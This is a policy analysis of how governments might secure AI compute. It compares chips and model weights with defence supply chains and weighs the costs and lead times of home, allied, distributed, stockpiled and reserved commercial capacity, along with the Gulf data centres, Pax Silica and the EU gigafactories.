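GAO made three recommendations, including a trial of contract terms that require suppliers to report where parts come from. The Pentagon agreed with all three and expected to finish by June 2026, but GAO's public tracker still lists them as open. The July 2026 order goes further than a trial and will require contractors to trace components, software and materials in critical supply chains back to their raw materials, according to Steptoe. The Pentagon has until mid-January 2027 to write the guidance, and the regulations will come later.

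GAO's latest report, *Space Supply Chains* (November 2026), suggests that progress is uneven. The Air Force had announced a service to monitor supply risks across its space programmes but had not named anyone to run it. GAO planned to study five programmes but dropped two because their managers had not examined their supply chains closely, according to DefenseScoop's *Space industrial base stretched thin amid low-orbit satellite constellation shift, GAO says* (2026).

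The main suppliers of AI compute should be easier to identify than those in defence supply chains, because a few companies dominate each of the most important steps. An official can name the likely chip designer, fab and memory makers in an afternoon. Finding out which data centre handles a particular task is harder, and the Pentagon's experience suggests that suppliers may refuse to say unless the contract already requires them to.

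### How chips and weights differ from weapons

**AI chips age faster than defence equipment.** The F-35 should fly into the second half of this century, and Trident has been in service since 1990. AI chips need replacing after three to five years, and a reserve of them shrinks relative to the world's AI compute even before then. If that compute keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a reserve equal to 1% of it today will equal about 0.09% in two years, even if every chip still works. A defence stockpile of titanium doesn't shrink in this way. But the short life of chips makes it easier to reverse a decision. A government that regrets its choice of supplier or host can switch at the next replacement, whereas an air force that regrets buying the F-35 may be tied to it for 40 years.

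Dependence on a particular data centre can be much weaker than dependence on a particular arms factory, because the work is easier to move. The Pentagon could not quickly move Turkey's factory tools to Texas, but a developer with reserved chips in another country can move a trained model there and resume service the same day. This advantage doesn't extend to chip factories.

A spy who steals model weights by copying them leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft, and the owner cannot get the copy back. Misplaced weapons can at least be found and returned. In August 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly flew six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana, and about a day and a half passed before anyone noticed, but the warheads were recoverable. Custody rules designed for bombs are therefore not enough for weights, because the owner also has to control every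 route by which data can leave.

Civilian customers buy most chips, whereas governments are the only customers for the F-35 and can dictate terms to its makers. Losing the Pentagon's business would hardly affect Nvidia. Satellites are a better comparison than fighter jets, because private owners have 94% of the American satellites in orbit. DefenseScoop reports that competition with commercial buyers has caused shortages of semiconductors and other parts, and that a lack of circuit boards has delayed launches of missile-warning satellites. In a chip shortage, a defence ministry without special powers would have to wait behind much larger customers.

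Compute is also often compared with oil. CSIS argues that oil comes from particular places, while compute depends on chips, software, energy and data centres, so no country can control all of it by holding one territory. This is right about data centres, but it understates the risk of relying on Taiwan's chip factories.

### Which defence tools suit compute

Rules on origin would do little to reduce dependence on foreign compute. The American ban on Chinese magnets and metals has exceptions for electronic devices and for some ordinary commercial products, so it may not apply to a standard AI server. Trump has ordered the Pentagon to review the exception for electronics. Even without that exception, the ban would allow chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea. If Washington banned those too, it would have to grant waivers at once, as it has with magnets. An origin rule is more useful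 for keeping Chinese components out of servers and power equipment when another source already exists. The Trusted Foundry programme was similarly limited because it left out standard commercial chips.

Priority orders are more promising. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can label an order as a priority, and the supplier must fill it before ordinary ones. This suits a market in which the military is a small customer. A 200-megawatt cluster for the armed forces would need less than 0.4% of American data-centre capacity, so the government could obtain it with little harm to other users. The cluster would still need a site secure enough for secret work. The power applies only within the United States, so it covers TSMC's fab in Arizona but not the ones in Taiwan, and it does not yet solve the problem of packaging.

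These orders are also a risk for America's allies, because Nvidia would have to fill the Pentagon's orders before a foreign ministry's. Washington has tried to reassure some allies through security-of-supply arrangements, in which each side agrees to help the other's defence orders get priority. India became the eighteenth partner in August 2024, and neither Taiwan nor the UAE was a partner at that point. The arrangements are not legally binding, and priority does not help if a factory has stopped production. They would work better for renting spare capacity in an undamaged allied data centre than for buying chips during a war over Taiwan.

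The national technology and industrial base is a legal category that treats companies in the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand as part of one defence economy for some purposes. A related change widened the definition of a "domestic" source, making it easier to spend American defence money abroad. The Pentagon made the first awards under the new definition in May 2024, funding cobalt and graphite projects at two Canadian companies. None of the four foreign members makes leading AI chips, high-bandwidth memory or the most advanced chipmaking machines, so the category is a poor fit for chip supply. It suits data centres better, because Canada and Australia have land, energy and long experience of sharing secrets with the United States.

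A second source protects a buyer if it is ready before the first one fails, but governments often decide that preparing one costs too much. The United States spent about $3 billion on an alternative engine for the F-35 and cancelled it in 2011, so every F-35 now uses engines from one company. Trump's July order requires contractors to find and test alternatives to suppliers under the influence of hostile states, and Steptoe notes that the order covers any component in the purchases the Pentagon selects. A second chip supplier would take years to prepare, but a second data centre is much easier because the same software can run on the same kind of chip elsewhere, and a ministry can test the switch over a weekend.

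### Are data centres the new military bases?

War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) argues that American-backed data centres in the Gulf are taking over work that military bases used to do. Its main example is Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, which came with a board seat and pushed G42 to drop Huawei. According to the essay, a partner that builds its AI on American chips and cloud services comes to depend on them, and Washington can set conditions, check compliance and cut off access if the partner breaks its promises.

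The essay also warned that the sites could become single points of failure and called them "targets and instruments of power". Iran's attacks five months later supported that warning.

The claim about influence has held up less well. According to the essay, American rules would still apply to the hardware abroad and give Washington a "real veto". But the security conditions on G42's chips ended in July 2026 along with the UAE's licence requirement. A base agreement usually lasts for years and binds both governments, whereas these conditions were mostly American regulations, which one department could remove without asking the host.

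A military base abroad also has armed guards and legal protections that a data centre lacks. American troops guard the bombs in Europe, and an agreement between governments protects those troops from some local prosecutions. In Abu Dhabi, G42 owns the buildings, and the American tenants' engineers are civilians who need visas and have no garrison or protected status. If the UAE cut the power, as Turkey did at Incirlik, generators would keep the chips running only as long as fuel could reach the site.

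The division of custody over nuclear bombs is still worth copying in part. A tenant of a foreign data centre can keep the encryption keys to its model weights at home, just as the United States keeps the codes for the bombs it stores in allied countries, so that the host cannot run the model without the tenant's consent. The comparison fails once the model is running, because the chips must then hold the weights in readable form, whereas governments have never had to share a bomb while it was in use.

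## Choosing between home sites, foreign sites and reserves

A government that does not want to depend on one foreign data centre can build at home, build with a close ally, spread its work over several hosts, keep spare chips, or pay for the right to take over commercial capacity in an emergency. The table compares these options for 10 megawatts of AI computing, enough for about 3,500 current Nvidia chips. The building costs are based on the reported price of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt, $30 million per megawatt. The lead times in the last three rows are rough judgements.

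| Option | Approximate cost for 10 MW | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Build at home | $300 million | 2 years in the United States, 3.5 in Germany |
| Build with a close ally | About $300 million | 2 to 3.5 years |
| Spread over three hosts | $450 million, if any two sites must carry the full load | Weeks if renting, years if building |
| Hold spare chips and servers | $210–240 million, losing almost a quarter of its value in the first year | Months from storage |
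| Reserve commercial capacity | Perhaps $24 million a year | Hours to days, if rehearsed |

### Why speed matters more than price

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries over 12 years. It estimates that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to its first running chips in the UAE (before the war), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These estimates exclude early planning and assume a helpful local government, such as that of Texas rather than Massachusetts.

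Chips and other computing equipment make up 70–80% of the capital cost and sell for similar prices everywhere, so a cheap location saves relatively little. Delay is expensive because a finished site of this size would earn nearly $200 million a month. In the model, a one-year delay costs an American site $543 million, or about 5.5% of its lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity costs it $441 million.

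GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* also found that total costs were similar in the UAE and the United States, and that energy was cheaper in the United States. It did not account for differences in how long it takes to connect a large site to the grid. In the newer model, the UAE's advantage is worth 3.5% of the site's value and comes largely from speed. A war can remove that advantage.

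| UAE scenario | Construction delay | Rise in non-IT building costs | Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | Value compared with a US site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

A Just Security article used the short-war assumptions to argue that returns in the UAE had probably fallen below those in the United States. Two of the article's three authors also built the model, so it is not independent confirmation.

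The insurance figures may be too low. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that $100 million of cover cost $5 million after the war began, ten times the rate in the short-war scenario. The assumed delay is harder to judge. Khazna finished the first buildings in Abu Dhabi about 19 months after the project was announced, despite the war, but they were not yet in service.

The model estimates what a company would earn, so it leaves out most of what a government worries about, including the risk of losing a site completely. At Stargate's price, a 100-megawatt site costs $3 billion, so one extra percentage point in the yearly chance of such a loss costs an average of $30 million a year, or $360 million over 12 years. That would cancel the UAE's whole pre-war advantage, even before counting stolen weights or interrupted military work.

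### Allied sites and spare capacity

In the model, some allied countries come close to the United States. If American projects took a year longer, Finland and Canada would overtake the United States, as would India, so a site in any of these countries is worth at most about 5.5% less than an American one. That is a modest loss to accept for a host with a lower risk of attack or seizure. Germany and South Korea are less attractive for urgent work because building there takes so long.

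A government that spreads its work over several hosts has to pay for spare capacity. To keep 10 megawatts after losing any one site, it needs a total of 20 megawatts split equally between two sites, 15 among three, or 12.5 among five. At $30 million per megawatt, the cost falls from $600 million with two sites to $450 million with three and $375 million with five. Each extra site also needs guards, backup power and secure connections, which offset part of that saving.

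In normal times, the spare capacity can run research jobs that the government is willing to stop when another site fails.

### Why stockpiled chips lose value

A reserve of chips in a warehouse could help protect against a crisis in Taiwan, but the chips would become outdated, because newer ones do more work for the same money. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that this improvement was about 30% a year.

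Suppose a government spends $225 million on the chips and servers for a 10-megawatt site and puts them in storage. If the trend continues, the price of buying the same computing power new will fall as follows:

- After one year: 225 ÷ 1.3, or $173 million
- After two years: 225 ÷ 1.3², or $133 million
- After four years: 225 ÷ 1.3⁴, or $79 million

The government loses $52 million of value in the first year without running any tasks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume in their model that chips in service have a useful life of four years. Stored chips may last longer physically, but they will use more electricity than newer ones for the same work.

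The trend applies to normal years. If Taiwan's factories stopped, prices would rise and the stockpile might be worth more than it had cost. The $52 million is therefore best seen as a high insurance premium. The insurance works only if the government has somewhere to install the chips, and a hall with 10 megawatts of power and cooling takes years to build.

A small stock of spare parts is a much better purchase. If 0.45% of chips need replacing each year, a 3,500-chip site would need about 16 replacements a year. A stock of 175 chips would cost roughly $11 million, including their share of the servers. It would last for years at that rate, or for one year if 5% of the chips failed.

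Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that countries cannot stockpile AI capabilities. This is true of models available only through a foreign company's service. But a government can store a model with publicly released weights and run it on its own chips if the better foreign service disappears.

### Reserving commercial capacity

Commercial data centres already have running chips, power and staff, so taking over part of one is faster than setting up stockpiled chips. The United States has a similar arrangement with airlines, the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which they promise aircraft for emergencies in return for access to government business. In August 2021 the Pentagon called up 18 airliners to help with the evacuation from Afghanistan.

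At the income assumed in the Carnegie model, 10 megawatts of capacity would earn its operator nearly $240 million a year. Keeping that capacity empty would cost almost as much each year as building the site. If the operator could use it until an emergency and charged the government a tenth of that income to reserve it, the fee would be about $24 million a year. The 10% is a guess, because there is no public market price for such an arrangement.

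The contract should name the customers who would lose their chips. Developers training models are the best candidates, because they can pause more easily than a hospital using the same data centre. The government also needs staff with security clearances and a model and data that are ready to load. It should practise the switch at least once a year.

This right is most reliable on a country's own territory. A foreign operator may receive a competing order from its own government. The legal power to take over a building also does not provide the passwords or software needed to run it.

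### Testing the case for building abroad

Supporters of American data centres in the Gulf mainly argue that the United States cannot build enough at home, that partners would otherwise turn to China, and that American technology brings influence.

**Home capacity is short.** AGSI notes that OpenAI has announced plans for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and another 10 gigawatts of chips designed with Broadcom, which together equal more than a third of current American data-centre capacity. Local opposition and slow grid connections make it hard to build that much quickly.

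But a shortage at home doesn't make the Gulf the best alternative, given how well Finland and Canada do in the model. A foreign site also can't relieve a shortage of chips, because every chip that goes to Abu Dhabi is one fewer for Texas. Construction at home may also become faster. On 19 November the Senate passed a bill to speed up reviews of power plants and transmission lines, according to *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026). The House still has to vote on it.

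The full five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would hold about 1.75 million current Nvidia chips, and Huawei makes too few chips to replace them soon. China may have more to offer in the 2030s, so the risk that partners would turn to China is a better argument for keeping good relations with the Gulf than for rushing to build there now.

Partners also have choices besides the United States and China. France and the UAE are planning a joint data-centre project worth more than $30 billion, and the Emirati investor MGX recently put more money into a Paris site that will serve the French AI company Mistral.

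**American technology brings influence.** Countries that use American chips come to depend on Washington, but countries that host the data centres gain influence too. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a country hosting even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute could do real harm if it could credibly threaten to switch that compute off.

This claim supports selling technology to the Gulf more than relying on data centres there. An American company can serve Emirati hospitals from Abu Dhabi and still train its next frontier model in Texas. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended roughly this kind of partnership, with secure data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia and safeguards to keep them from overtaking America in compute. The Commerce Department weakened the case for such a partnership in July 2026 when it dropped the security conditions on the UAE's chips.

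### President Trump's tax threat

On 20 November 2026 President Trump said American companies that built data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". He argued that China would otherwise "take all of them", a concern commonly used to argue for foreign sites. He also said his administration would stop a proposed data centre in Finland (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*).

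Trump gave no tax rate or start date and said he had not yet told his own officials. As of early December, there was no public sign of a bill or an executive order. A new tax would normally need approval from Congress, and Democrats won control of both chambers in November, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies* (2026).

Even a moderate tax could change where companies build. The UAE's pre-war advantage was worth about $350 million over the life of a 100-megawatt site, so a tax above that amount would have removed it. But a tax wouldn't fix the power shortage at home, so a company facing a two-year wait for a grid connection might pay the tax or build nothing.

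The threat also applies to all kinds of work alike. Keeping frontier training in the United States would reduce the risk of foreign seizure, but Amazon's German cloud exists because its customers want their data in Europe. If a tax drove Amazon out, those customers would probably choose a European provider over one in Virginia. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggests that uncertainty over American policy could help Gulf technology companies as well. A limit on the share of a company's compute in any one country, like the 7% cap in the abandoned Diffusion Rule, would address the security problem more directly.

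The threat matters to allies even if it never becomes law, because a government that expects an American company to build its next data centre now has to allow for the US government blocking it.

### What Pax Silica offers

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that more than 20 countries supported it by June 2026, including new signatories Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina. The United States committed $50 million and announced Pax Pass, a system meant to help valuable AI goods move between members.

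In November the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration that protecting AI supply chains is a shared task (PTI's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)). The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026)).

Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) describes a proposed $250 million fund and raises questions about who will finance and monitor it. That sum is small for this industry and would build about eight megawatts of data centre capacity at Stargate's price. The ten-nation group may still be useful for tracing components or agreeing on export rules. But a defence ministry shouldn't count membership as reserved capacity, because the announced measures don't include any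 promise of chips or computing time for members in a crisis.

### Europe's AI gigafactories

The EU wants seven AI "gigafactories", large data centres for training and running advanced models, to open by mid-2028. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reported that the EU was offering €10 billion when it invited bids on 30 July 2026. That total includes money from member states, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*, and the EU hopes private investors will add €20 billion. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion had been committed by then.

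The European Commission expects each site to cost at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). At Stargate's price, that would pay for 150–190 megawatts, or roughly 53,000 to 67,000 chips. The whole €30 billion would pay for about 1.1 gigawatts, slightly more than Stargate UAE's first phase. The gigafactories could therefore give European governments and companies useful capacity under European law, but they would still use American chips and would not make Europe an equal of the United States.

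In October the EU moved the deadline for AI gigafactory bids from 12 November to 3 December because it had received none (Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026)). The absence of bids is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since bidders often wait until the last days and 76 groups had expressed interest in 2025. A consortium that includes Nokia and Telia has since announced a bid to spread one gigafactory across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026).

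Nscale, ByteDance's supplier in Norway, is also a member of that consortium. The participating governments should decide whether Chinese companies may rent at the site, because it would fall under the new American licensing rule if enough of them did.

### What a middle-sized country can afford

At $30 billion, a gigawatt campus would cost nearly a tenth of Portugal's yearly economic output. Portugal has instead offered up to €200 million for computing time at a proposed gigafactory in Sines, and EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, would match that amount (The Portugal Brief, *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid*, 2026).

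At the commercial rates assumed in the Carnegie model, the combined €400 million would rent about 1,300 chips for five years. A government that commits years ahead should get a better price. The same money could build a site of about 15 megawatts with over 5,000 chips, but the government would also have to pay for electricity, staff and replacements.

Owning a site makes most sense for work that is both constant and essential. Replacing the computing equipment at a 10-megawatt site every four years would cost about $56 million a year, and electricity would add roughly $7 million at American prices. The annual total, excluding staff and security, is less than the price of one F-35.

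Such a site could run finished models for the armed forces and emergency services. Its 3,500 chips could also repeat Meta's 2024 Llama 3 training run in about three and a half months, but they could not match the clusters that train today's frontier models. For less urgent work, the country could rent computing capacity from commercial providers or share an allied site.

A country that buys computing time in a shared gigafactory should agree in advance who gets to use the chips in an emergency. Portugal's payment for a share of Sines would not guarantee its ministries extra capacity in a crisis if every other customer had an equal claim.
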